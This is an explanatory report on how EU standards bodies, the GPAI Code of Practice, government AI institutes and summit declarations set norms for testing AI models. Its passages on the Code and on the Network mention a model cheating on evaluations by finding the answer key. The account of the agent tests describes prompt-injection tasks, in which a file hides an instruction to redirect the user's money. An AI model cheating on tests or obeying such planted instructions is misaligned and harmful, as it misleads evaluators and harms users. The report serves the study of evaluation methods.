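On 6 October 2026, the Commission proposed changing the general rules for European standards, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026). The Brussels Times reports that the changes are meant to cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. The Commission would set clearer deadlines and clarify when it can use common specifications. In urgent or highly specialised cases, other standards organisations could contribute, and companies could use interim results to support a claim of conformity.

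A standard that takes four years from the request of May 2023 would be ready in May 2027, seven months before the first postponed duties apply. One that takes six years would be ready in May 2029, after all the postponed duties have begun to apply. EN 18286 took less than four years.

Allowing companies to rely on interim results could help more than faster voting, since they could use the settled parts of a draft while experts debated the rest. It would also give some legal weight to text that has not been through the full process. The Parliament and the EU's governments have yet to approve the proposal, so it may not speed up the current AI standards.

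### Who writes the rules?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying in the EU, argues that large technology companies dominate JTC 21 and that the public can't see what they do there. It complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025, and she opened an inquiry that September.

The complaint relies on two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court held that the Commission must monitor the standards organisations' work in detail. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found that harmonised standards are part of EU law. Euronews (2024) reported that the court also found an "overriding public interest" in disclosing such standards, and so overturned the Commission's refusal to give two non-profits access to them. Corporate Europe Observatory argues that the public should therefore also be able to find out who writes the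 standards and read the minutes of their meetings.

The Commission replied on 12 February 2026, according to the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026). It argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it. In its view, drafts, minutes and experts' contributions have no legal effect, so the 2024 ruling does not cover them. The Commission added that publishing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations.

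This is a reasonable reading of the ruling, but it does little to help anyone who wants to influence a standard, because the experts have already made their choices by the time the Official Journal cites the text. A patients' group could read the finished rule on accuracy without learning that the maker of a diagnostic tool had asked for a weaker one.

CEN-CENELEC's code of conduct forbids committee participants from revealing who said what outside the official minutes unless the speakers agree. Other CEN-CENELEC rules restrict working documents to the organisations involved. JTC 21's online document platform shows which national body appointed each expert, but not who employs them. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations, the Commission said it had no documents containing them.

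The European Commission pointed out in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that transparency is a principle of standard-setting and part of the committee's code of conduct. CEN and CENELEC say that they have done more to inform the public about AI standards than about others. They mention a website, a LinkedIn group, and a newsletter that ETUC coordinates, which has about 500 subscribers. They also point to the public enquiry. These efforts help people learn what the committee is working on, but they don't show whose arguments prevailed.

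The two sides also disagree about who the experts are. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members of JTC 21 and found that 55% represented companies or consultancies, 23 people (16%) came from universities and 13 (9%) came from civil society, according to an unsigned article, *Big tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*. The Commission instead cites a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group launched in March 2025. In that survey, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

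Both figures could be correct. A self-employed consultant might count as a corporate interest in the first and as an independent in the second, and the questionnaire's respondents may not be the same people Corporate Europe Observatory identified. Outsiders can't easily settle the question, because the full survey results are on the committee's internal platform. The Commission has no official statistics of its own.

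A headcount is a poor measure of influence because it gives the same weight to someone who attends one meeting a month as to someone whose employer pays them to work on the draft full time. Some groups with few experts also hold important positions. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, chairs the working group responsible for the drafts on quality management and risk management. ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness, and ANEC, a consumer organisation, has experts in every working group.

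Each year the EU contributes an average of €1.37 million to ANEC and €366,000 to ETUC for all their work on standards, of which AI is only one part. The Commission acknowledges that such groups still struggle with the cost and length of the process.

Corporate Europe Observatory also wants rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that such a rule would exclude companies that make AI systems, and with them much of the technical knowledge the committee needs. That is a good argument against banning people with conflicts of interest, but a weak one against requiring them to disclose their employers. Disclosure would let an engineer from a large AI company stay on the committee while informing readers of the standard that she had taken part.

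On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman also asked the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). She can't force the Commission to comply. The Commission's own proposal of October 2026 could have more effect, since it would write into law new transparency duties for standards bodies and free access to the standards that support EU legislation.

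### The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Commission's guidelines apply this label to models that can generate language and took more than 10^23 computing operations to train. Developers have additional duties if their models pose "systemic risks", such as use in a major cyberattack or loss of human control. These duties include evaluating the models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art".

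As of October 2026, the Commission had not yet asked anyone to write harmonised standards for these models. It refers developers instead to the Code of Practice, which they can use to show that they comply with the Act. But according to the Parliament's research note, only a harmonised standard gives them the presumption of conformity.

The Code came about very differently from EN 18286. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, appointed independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One chair was Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who also leads the *International AI Safety Report*. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments could comment, but the chairs decided what to write.

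The first draft of the Code came out in November 2024, the second in December and the third in March 2025. The final version followed on 10 July 2025, a little over nine months after the first plenary meeting. Neither national bodies nor the participants voted on it. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents EU governments, then confirmed that the Code was an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

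This was much faster than JTC 21's work, partly because no group of participants could hold up the text by refusing to agree. It also gave a few people a great deal of power. A company or civil society group that lost an argument in the working groups had no ballot in which to try again. However, anyone could read the successive drafts and see what the chairs had changed, which is not possible with JTC 21's working documents.

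The Code's Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk, contains the most detailed evaluation duties. Companies that sign it promise their evaluations will have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the test measures what it is supposed to measure. If a model finds the answer key, as Sol did in METR's tests, a high score does not show that it can do the task. External validity means the result also holds outside the test, for example when a real attacker gives the model better tools. Reproducibility means other people get a similar result when they use the same data and methods.

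These principles are good, but they don't set a scoring rule, so two companies could both follow them and treat cheating differently, as long as each could defend its choice. The Code also requires capability elicitation.

Testing by outsiders was one of the more demanding duties in the third draft, and it remained in the final text. Companies must let qualified independent evaluators test a model unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or unless they looked for qualified evaluators early enough and could not find any. The second exception is understandable because few organisations can do this work, but it could become a loophole if companies offer evaluators too little time or money.

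Most of the leading Western developers signed the whole Code in the summer of 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It therefore accepted the evaluation duties but must show in other ways that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright, the subjects of the other two chapters.

Meta refused to sign any part of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond what the AI Act required. The Act's duties still apply to Meta's general-purpose models, so the company has to show the AI Office in some other way that it meets them.

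## How do government AI institutes agree on testing methods?

Government AI institutes agree on testing methods mostly by running the same tests, working out why their scores differ, and then writing guidance. They do this through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which completed its first guide in July 2026. As far as is publicly known, they don't vote. The members call what they agree on "consensus". Unlike ISO and IEC, the Network doesn't define the word in its guide or in the posts leading up to it. Nor do these documents explain what happens when a member objects.

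The guide deals with some of the choices of method that the EU's Code of Practice leaves to developers.

### Ten members and a new name

The Network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In San Diego in December 2025, they confirmed the Network's new name and made the UK its coordinator.

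The UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the Network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. AI minister Kanishka Narayan called trust "the foundation of progress", and the department added that public trust is vital if people are to use AI. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) is more political, listing the aims of US participation as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, written from outside the Network, describes a change of mandate as well as name.

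By then, Britain and the US had removed "safety" from the names of their institutes. The UK's became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the American one became CAISI.

The Network's work suggests that its new name reflected a real change, though the evidence is mixed. Its first joint test, in 2024, used school maths problems and had little to do with danger. The two tests it published in 2025 covered crime, privacy, fraud and hacking. The 2026 guide is mostly about measuring what models can do, and it leaves out attacks on their safeguards. Measuring abilities still matters for safety, for example to find out whether a model can write a working cyberattack, but the guide's stated purpose is to build trust and support "confident adoption".

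### What the joint tests found

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same open model, Llama 3.1 405B. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, explains that the institutes knew the benchmarks were probably too easy to tell good models apart, but used them to learn how to test together.

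On the maths problems, Singapore's first score was 89.9% and the American one was 96.4%, although both institutes had given the model the same eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. They shared their code and records with the British team and traced the gap to the software that extracted the final answer from the model's text and to the limit on how long its reasoning could be. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%, so the testing software had caused almost the whole gap.

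A reading test, in which some questions have no answer in the text, produced a different kind of disagreement. The institutes scored the answers using F1, which penalises both wrong and missing words.

| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| UK | 0 | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| US | 0 | Yes | Detailed | 82.7 |

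This time the American score was more than nine points higher than the British one, and there was no bug to fix. The Americans had spent more time improving their prompts. Their score is the better estimate of what the model can do, but the British one may be closer to what a casual user would get.

Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second exercise, published in February 2025. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), members tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi and Kiswahili. They produced 6,000 translated prompts on subjects such as privacy and crime. Singapore ran the tests in every language, a language model graded the answers, and people who knew each language checked the grades.

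The automated grades looked broadly similar across languages, but the human reviewers disagreed with them in several, particularly Telugu and Farsi. Without those reviewers, the institutes could easily have concluded that the models' safeguards worked about equally well in every language. The reviewers also found that even detailed instructions left room for interpretation in their own grading, and they asked for more precise criteria.

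The second exercise also had a cybersecurity part, in which the UK ran Mistral Large on two benchmarks, one of them from France. Members had learned from the maths problems and agreed on the prompts beforehand, which made the results quicker to review.

### Testing agents

The third exercise tested AI agents. Nine members took part, but the United States did not. The European Commission announced the exercise in July 2025 (*AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*), and Seah, Zheng and colleagues published the full results in January 2026 (*International Joint Testing Exercise*).

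Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It gave two models, which the report doesn't name, simulated tools and 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some tasks, the user asked the agent to do something harmful, such as retrieve another person's chat history. In others, the user's request was harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money to someone else.

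The larger model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. An agent could fail by doing harm, but also by refusing a harmless request or, in some tasks, by being unable to use its tools. A single pass rate therefore mixes safety with competence, and Seah and colleagues recommend separate rates for different kinds of task.

Canada's reviewers found that the models often began a harmful task in Farsi but only partly finished it, because they couldn't operate the translated tools. The reviewers expect the models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves.

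Small differences in counting may also have affected the figures. The larger model's pass rate in English is 57.1% in Canada's appendix and 60% in France's. Excluding eight unscorable runs from the total would produce a gap of this size, but neither appendix includes an explanation.

Two other models acted as judges. Their ratings differed from the human reviewers' on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. They were usually too lenient, and in one case they rated a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. In Mandarin, however, both were stricter than the humans, so lowering every automated score by the same amount would not solve the problem.

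The UK led the cybersecurity part, working with Australia and the EU's AI Office. They ran two open models on 119 hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each, and changed one setting at a time. Most settings made little difference. Doubling the amount of text a model could process, from 2.5 million to five million tokens, led to almost no additional successes. Making more than five attempts per challenge did little to reduce the uncertainty in the results.

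The exception was temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. A higher temperature hurt one of the two models, but the report is inconsistent about which one. It is Model E in the detailed analysis and Model F in the summary. The analysis is more likely to be right, because two separate parts of it give the same result. Anyone who relied on the summary to choose settings would probably adjust the wrong model.

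The test environment also contained faults. On the easier set of challenges, an automated search found signs of them in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. One prompt included an instruction for the agent to open "encrypt.txt" when the file's name was "encrypt.py". Four out of ten attempts failed as a result, and a tester who looked only at the final score would have attributed those failures to the model.

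### Who runs the tests

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines each member's documented role in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring method.

Kenya and Canada are the only members with no documented model runs in any exercise. Canada is rich, so a lack of money can't be the whole explanation. Adan and colleagues note that the records don't show whether either country wanted a bigger role.

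The division of work matters because an institute that has never run a test will find it harder to challenge the method. It might notice that the automated judge misreads Kiswahili, for example, but it would have to ask another institute to change the judge and repeat the test. The study recommends that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. That would probably slow joint tests, but it would also let more members check each other's results.

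As of November 2026, Adan and colleagues had found no later joint exercise by the Network. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) mentions that Singapore and South Korea have tested agents together.

### From San Diego to the guide

The guide came out of the San Diego meeting, where members held workshops with researchers and companies. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists the eight areas of agreement and five open questions that the Network published in February 2026. The table shows them beside the subjects the guide later excluded.

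| Subject | Agreed in February | Left open or outside the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Set a clear objective before testing | Open: whether a test needs a "risk model", a theory of how the measured ability could lead to real harm |
| Settings | Choose settings that suit the aim, such as best performance or ordinary use | Open: what to prioritise when time and money are short |
| Quality | Check for errors; estimate uncertainty and make tests realistic | Outside: how to interpret the results |
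| Openness | Explain methods so that others can repeat the test | Open: what to keep secret |
| Reports | Describe each evaluation separately; make the main findings easy to understand | Open: how flexible report templates should be |
| Coverage | Consider different languages and cultures | Open: how to test whole AI systems. Outside: red teaming, agents, propensity tests and human uplift studies, among others |

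A propensity test measures how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, such as lying to a user. A human uplift study measures how much better people do a task with AI than without it, for instance using only internet search.

The Network finished the guide in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published a summary that month, *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). In standards terms, the members have approved and endorsed the text, but nobody has to follow it.

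Individual members have also proposed answers to the open questions. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises three of them. In one, France's institute suggests starting with quick, cheap tests and deciding in advance which results would change a decision. In another, Singapore's institute covers whole systems, such as a customer service chatbot with its filters and company data, and concludes that results are still hard to compare between systems because each has a different job.

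Canada's answer, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, is the most useful for a future reporting standard. It argues for openness by default, with exceptions for information such as weapons-related questions and working methods for bypassing safeguards. It also asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer. This rule would have required METR to disclose OpenAI's right to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, as METR did voluntarily.

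Canada also explains why a score alone isn't enough. If a model answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival with 87 correct answers may be no better. ISED finds templates useful but warns that rigid ones could encourage people to game them. These are individual members' views, and the Network has not turned them into common rules.

### How the guide works in practice

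Suppose a government hires a company to test how well a model finds flaws in software. The Network would first have the company define the ability it will measure (the "construct"). Finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills, so the company should measure them separately. It should also state what the test leaves out, such as certain programming languages.

The company then looks for existing benchmarks and checks whether they fit. It should read some of the questions itself. If every leading model already scores 98%, the benchmark can't distinguish between them, and if the questions are public, the model may have seen them in training. Human scores are a useful comparison if enough people took the test.

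For the next step, elicitation, the guide recommends splitting the test questions into three groups that don't overlap, so that the company doesn't fit its prompts to the questions it is scored on. The company uses two to five questions to explore how the model behaves, 70–80% to tune its prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. It must not look at the last group while tuning. The Network calls breaking this rule one of the most common and serious mistakes in this kind of work.

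Splitting the questions makes the final score less precise because fewer questions count towards it. With 200 questions, the company might use five to explore, 145 to tune and 50 for the final score. If the model gets about 83% of those 50 right, the uncertainty is roughly ten percentage points in either direction, which is too much to separate two similar models. According to the guide, the percentages are only a rule of thumb, and a very large benchmark needs a smaller share for tuning.

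The next problem is grading. A fixed rule can check whether the model named the right line of code, but a written explanation may need a human or another model to judge it. If the company uses a model as the judge, it has to compare a representative sample of the model's grades with human grades. The guide sets no limit on how much disagreement is acceptable, which is a significant gap because the Network's own model judges had disagreed with people on up to 41% of tasks.

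Before the full test, the company should do a small trial run. It should ask each question several times, because answers can vary even at a temperature of zero. It also has to keep complete records, including the model version, the settings, the code and the name of the hosting service, since the same model can have different abilities on different hosts.

Finally, the company looks for errors, especially in failed or unusual runs. If its early scores are well below the developer's, it may be testing a faulty copy of the model. If the model's output refers to being in a test, the company should report this and discuss how it might affect the result.

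Most of these rules would have helped in the joint tests. With better records and an agreed way to extract answers, the members would have explained Singapore's maths score sooner, and they found the misnamed file by reading the failed runs.

### Why the members agreed on some subjects and not others

The Network says it chose automated tests because new third-party evaluators will probably start with them. That reason is sensible but doesn't explain all the exclusions. The members may have agreed where the science was already settled, or where little was at stake.

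Much of the guide meets both conditions. Holding back test data and reporting uncertainty are ordinary good practice in statistics. They also place little burden on members, because neither requires a government to publish an embarrassing result or declare a model unsafe. Since these rules meet both conditions, we can't tell from them which one mattered more.

The question of what to do with limited money is more informative, because members left it open even though it is hardly a sensitive subject. It seems that a lack of knowledge can prevent agreement even when the stakes are low. In February 2025 the Network said that researchers still needed to find out why models perform differently across languages. A year later, members were able to agree on that subject without settling the science, because they said only that evaluators should "consider" it.

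The Network left out tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, along with the rest of red teaming. This choice is harder to explain by science alone, because the Network acknowledges that testers can automate these tests, and its members had already run them in ten languages. The results are more sensitive, since they suggest whether a company's safeguards work. But there was also a problem with the method, because the automated graders had performed poorly on these tests.

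The stakes are highest when governments interpret results. If a model solves 60% of a set of hacking challenges, a government still has to decide whether that is dangerous, and the guide doesn't help with the decision. The guide also has no rule requiring members to accept an unwelcome conclusion about a model. Unsettled science is enough to explain why the guide excludes agents and propensity tests, but the members haven't yet shown that they can agree when a result would have consequences.

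The institutes' next challenge will be agreeing on how to test agents. At the Seoul meeting, UK AISI said that members would work on further guidance, with particular attention to what agents can do. A common rule for scoring runs in which an agent cheats would be an advance, since METR has had to use its own.

### The advantage of writing the first draft

The guide's main starting point was NIST AI 800-2, an American draft on automated benchmark tests that NIST published for public comment in January 2026. When the Network announced its areas of agreement a month later, NIST said that they reflected many of CAISI's efforts, including this draft. NIST had an interest in claiming credit, but the British coordinator, UK AISI, also singles out the draft as the most notable of the documents the guide builds on.

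The guide refers to the draft ten times before its bibliography. It bases its three design principles (comparability, similarity to real conditions, and cost control) on the draft, and points readers to it for details on choosing benchmarks, adjusting settings and writing code.

When a country brings a usable draft, the other members discuss that draft's structure and choice of subjects. A member that wants something different has to write an alternative and persuade the rest to switch. The drafting country's advantage can also outlast the negotiations, because evaluators who follow the Network's guide need the American document for many of the details, and NIST can revise that document by itself. NIST says CAISI will keep advocating for US interests in the Network.

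Taking part in the joint tests seems to matter less. The United States missed the third one, but the members who took part used the US institute CAISI's version of one of the two hacking benchmarks.

The guide does not follow the American approach in everything. The Network calls getting the best out of a model "capability elicitation", as UK AISI does, whereas NIST calls it "performance optimisation". The three-way split of questions comes from a British protocol, and some of the advice on metrics and graders refers to a Singaporean starter kit. The guide also recommends two pieces of testing software, the UK's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot.

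The bibliography lists documents from the American, British and Singaporean governments and the European Commission, but none from the governments of the other six members. Those six may have shaped the text in closed meetings. Still, a member that wants to influence the guidance on agents would do well to bring a written method and software that others can run.

### How the guidance could enter formal standards

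The guide would have to go through a standards body to become a formal standard. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three groups of countries that could write standards with the institutes' help.

The first group is the countries that signed the Seoul Declaration of 2024, most of which now belong to the Network. According to the paper, this group would be fast and expert but have low legitimacy because so few countries take part. The second group includes the United States and China, possibly with others, and might suit subjects such as incident response plans. The third is the broad membership of SC 42, which has the most legitimacy but is slow and has less expertise.

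The paper suggests that the first group would be well suited to setting safety thresholds for advanced models. The Network has not set any so far. Although its members share many interests and have agreed on how to run a test, they have not agreed on which scores should concern them.

The easiest way for an institute to influence ISO and IEC standards is to have its national standards body appoint one of its researchers to a working group of SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI. The researcher can then propose wording from the guide. A country can also submit its own methods, as Singapore did with ISO/IEC 42119-8. The institutes have no vote in either case.

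SC 42 could also turn the guide into a publicly available specification, which needs only a simple majority. The guide mostly gives advice and leaves many choices to the evaluator, so someone would first have to rewrite it with firmer requirements, such as a minimum number of attempts or a limit on disagreement between human and automated graders. The Network has not yet agreed on those details.

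In Europe, a developer could cite the guide as evidence that its methods are up to date even if the guide doesn't become a standard, because the AI Office belongs to the Network and the guide refers to the Code of Practice. The Paris Declaration of November 2026 mentions the Network, but political support from governments doesn't make the Network's guidance binding.

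## How do summits and the United Nations adopt safety norms?

Summits adopt safety norms either by negotiating a text that every participant accepts or by inviting governments and companies to sign one. The UN General Assembly passes resolutions, often without a vote. None of these procedures makes a norm on AI testing legally binding, so "adopted" here means endorsed. But the procedure affects who endorses a text and how strict its terms are.

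### Four ways to agree on a text

A communiqué is the joint statement that a group such as the G7 or G20 issues at the end of a meeting. In the weeks before, officials go through a draft line by line and put square brackets around any words that a delegation disputes. If the draft says that companies "must" let outsiders test a model before its release, one government might accept only "should", another might prefer "are encouraged to", and a third might want to add "where appropriate". The final sentence is usually one that the least willing government will accept, but no member can easily claim later that it never agreed to it.

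The host of a sign-on declaration writes a draft, consults likely supporters and then collects signatures. A government that dislikes the text can refuse to sign, but it can't stop others from signing. This lets the host keep stronger wording if it is willing to lose some signatures. But hosts also weaken texts to win particular signatories, so a short list of supporters doesn't guarantee a demanding declaration. Companies can sign too, which they can't do with a G7 communiqué or a UN resolution.

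In the General Assembly, one or more states sponsor a draft resolution and discuss it with the other members. If nobody asks for a vote, the Assembly adopts it without one. A state that has doubts may let the resolution pass and then give a speech about the paragraphs it doesn't accept. In March 2024 the Assembly adopted its first general resolution on AI without a vote. The United States drafted it, and more than 120 countries co-sponsored it. The resolution encouraged states to promote testing for risks before anyone deploys an AI system, but it did not specify who should run the tests or what should happen if a system failed.

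Any state can ask for a recorded vote, which shows how each country voted. Most resolutions need a simple majority of the states voting yes or no, and resolutions on a few important subjects need two-thirds. Sponsors can therefore keep wording that a few states reject, but those states may be the ones whose behaviour the resolution is supposed to change.

### What happens when every state has a veto

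The UN talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person choosing each one, show how one determined government can block a decision that requires consensus. Countries have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. By custom, they decide only by consensus. The chair can't set aside an objection, whereas the leadership of an ISO or IEC committee can if it decides the objection isn't important enough to hold up a standard.

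The countries agreed on 11 non-binding guiding principles in 2019, including that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons. At a conference in December 2021, many governments wanted to start negotiating a treaty, but Russia, India and the United States were among those that opposed binding rules, and the conference agreed only to keep talking.

Supporters of a treaty then took the subject to the General Assembly, where Austria led a resolution in 2023. It passed by 152 votes to four, with 11 abstentions, and Russia and India voted against it. Their opposition could have blocked the text in Geneva, but in New York the four opposing votes were less than 3% of those cast for or against. A second resolution in 2024 set up consultations that took place in New York in May 2025.

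Even so, the resolution could only ask the UN Secretary-General to collect countries' views and write a report. It couldn't require Russia to change any of its weapons. The Geneva talks continued because a treaty without the main military powers would not cover many of the weapons that worry its supporters.

Advocates of AI testing would face much the same choice between a majority vote and consensus. A large majority in the General Assembly could call for independent tests of frontier models, but most of those states would have no frontier developer to regulate. Consensus would give the United States and China more reason to take the result seriously, but it would also let them remove anything they disliked.

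### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

UN members have so far agreed more easily on forums for discussing AI than on rules for it. In September 2024 they adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of political commitments on technology that included plans for a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI governance. Settling how the panel and dialogue would work took another 11 months. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations, and the General Assembly adopted the resulting resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025.

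The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes candidates after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. A country that accepted the panel in principle can therefore still object to its members and ask for a vote on them.

The panel reviews existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI, and doesn't run its own tests. The resolution calls for an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel could therefore report that automated graders make more mistakes in some languages than in others, but it is not supposed to tell governments to require human reviewers. This limit probably made the panel easier to accept. It also leaves governments to decide what, if anything, to do about the findings.

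Governments, companies and civil society discuss such questions at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The resolution scheduled the first Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. It said the Geneva meeting would end with a summary by the co-chairs instead of a negotiated text. Such a summary can record that many speakers want common tests, but it doesn't commit any of them to using one. In 2027, the co-chairs are also supposed to seek "common understandings" among governments. That will be the Dialogue's first real opportunity to endorse a norm on testing, and the wording will again depend on what the most reluctant governments will accept.

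The Security Council can impose duties on every UN member, but the United States, China, Russia, France and the UK can each veto its resolutions. A binding rule on testing would therefore need the United States and China, the two countries that lead in frontier AI, to support it or at least abstain. The Council held a meeting on AI on 23 September 2026.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which gives developers of the most powerful systems a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing and evaluations. The declaration doesn't name any tests or describe a result that should stop a release.

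A smaller group went further the next day. Ten countries and the EU, together with companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, supported a statement that governments should have a role in testing new models before and after release. China was not part of this group. Leaving it out made agreement easier, but meant that the statement did not cover testing of Chinese models.

Sixteen companies initially signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. They promised to assess the risks of their frontier models at every stage, including before deployment, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless reduced. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

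That last promise is stronger than anything governments had agreed at Bletchley, but each company sets its own thresholds. Two companies could test equally capable models for their ability to help with biological weapons, get the same results and reach opposite decisions without either breaking its promise. The commitments also give companies wide discretion over outside testing. Companies should consider the results of internal and external evaluations "as appropriate", such as those by independent evaluators or their home governments. They should also explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved in assessing risks.

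Under the Seoul text, companies were to publish their safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but several missed that deadline.

By 2025 the summits' organisers had turned to other subjects as well as safety. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) also covers access to AI, jobs and energy use. It praises the work done at Bletchley and Seoul and notes the companies' voluntary commitments, but adds no testing requirement. China was among the 58 countries that signed, according to The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025). The United States and the UK did not sign.

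The British government, which had started the summits, complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal enough with national security. A spokesperson said Britain would sign only what was in its national interest, as Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry. A host would have had a hard time satisfying both governments, even with a text this mild.

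The New Delhi summit in February 2026 recovered the missing signatures. Eighty-six countries and two international organisations endorsed its declaration, including the United States and China. The declaration refers to industry's voluntary measures and to a "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices. In separate commitments, companies promised to improve evaluations in different languages and settings, which is useful because the Network's automated graders had trouble with some languages. But no signatory had to test a model for dangerous abilities, which may help explain why so many governments were willing to sign.

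Two more meetings of leaders followed in 2026. Political leaders discussed AI with the heads of AI companies at the G7 summit in Evian on 17 June (ABC Color, *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas*, 2026). On 21 September, leaders from more than 20 countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced systems. France did not sign their appeal (headline of Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*). The Paris Declaration of 9 November lists the Evian meeting and a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" among the efforts it builds on. That call is probably the September appeal, in which case France praised a text it had declined to sign seven weeks earlier.

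| Text | Who should test | For what | Who checks | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Developers of frontier AI | Safety, especially harmful capabilities | Nobody specified | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | The companies that signed | Severe risks, judged against each company's own thresholds | The companies, with outsiders "as appropriate" | 16 companies at first, including Google and Meta |
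| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Nobody specified | Nothing specified | Nobody specified | 58 countries, including China but not the US or UK |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Nobody required to | Nothing required; shared tools and benchmarks available | Nobody specified | 86 countries and two organisations, including the US and China |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Developers, with support from governments and researchers | Misuse, such as cyberattacks and weapons; loss of control | National authorities and independent evaluators, with qualifiers | Nine governments and nine companies, without the US, China, Google or Meta |

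The number of signatures is a poor guide to how much a text requires. The two texts with the most signatures in the table do not require testing, while the two that cover testing in most detail had far fewer supporters, mostly companies or allies of the host.

### What the Paris Declaration promises

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Declaration, also called the Paris Call, after months in which AI agents had hacked or tried to hack companies and governments. About 50 people took part, many by video. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) reproduces the full text, and its promises vary widely in strength.

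Governments, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Shared technical standards, tools and methods would support it. The framework should particularly address misuse for cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and risks from autonomous or misaligned models, including loss of control. The signatories set no deadline and appoint no one to write the framework.

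The Network is the obvious candidate. The signatories recognise the role it "can play" in making methods and results easier to compare, but give it no task or money. Its July 2026 guide would be a reasonable starting point for measuring what a model can do, but it would help much less with loss of control, because it leaves out agents and tests of how a model tends to behave.

The signatories also agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standardised format and to create a public repository, which could include red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools and stress test results. This is probably the most useful promise in the text for comparing models. For instance, if the format had a field for how testers counted cheating, readers could see why GPT-5.6 Sol had such different scores.

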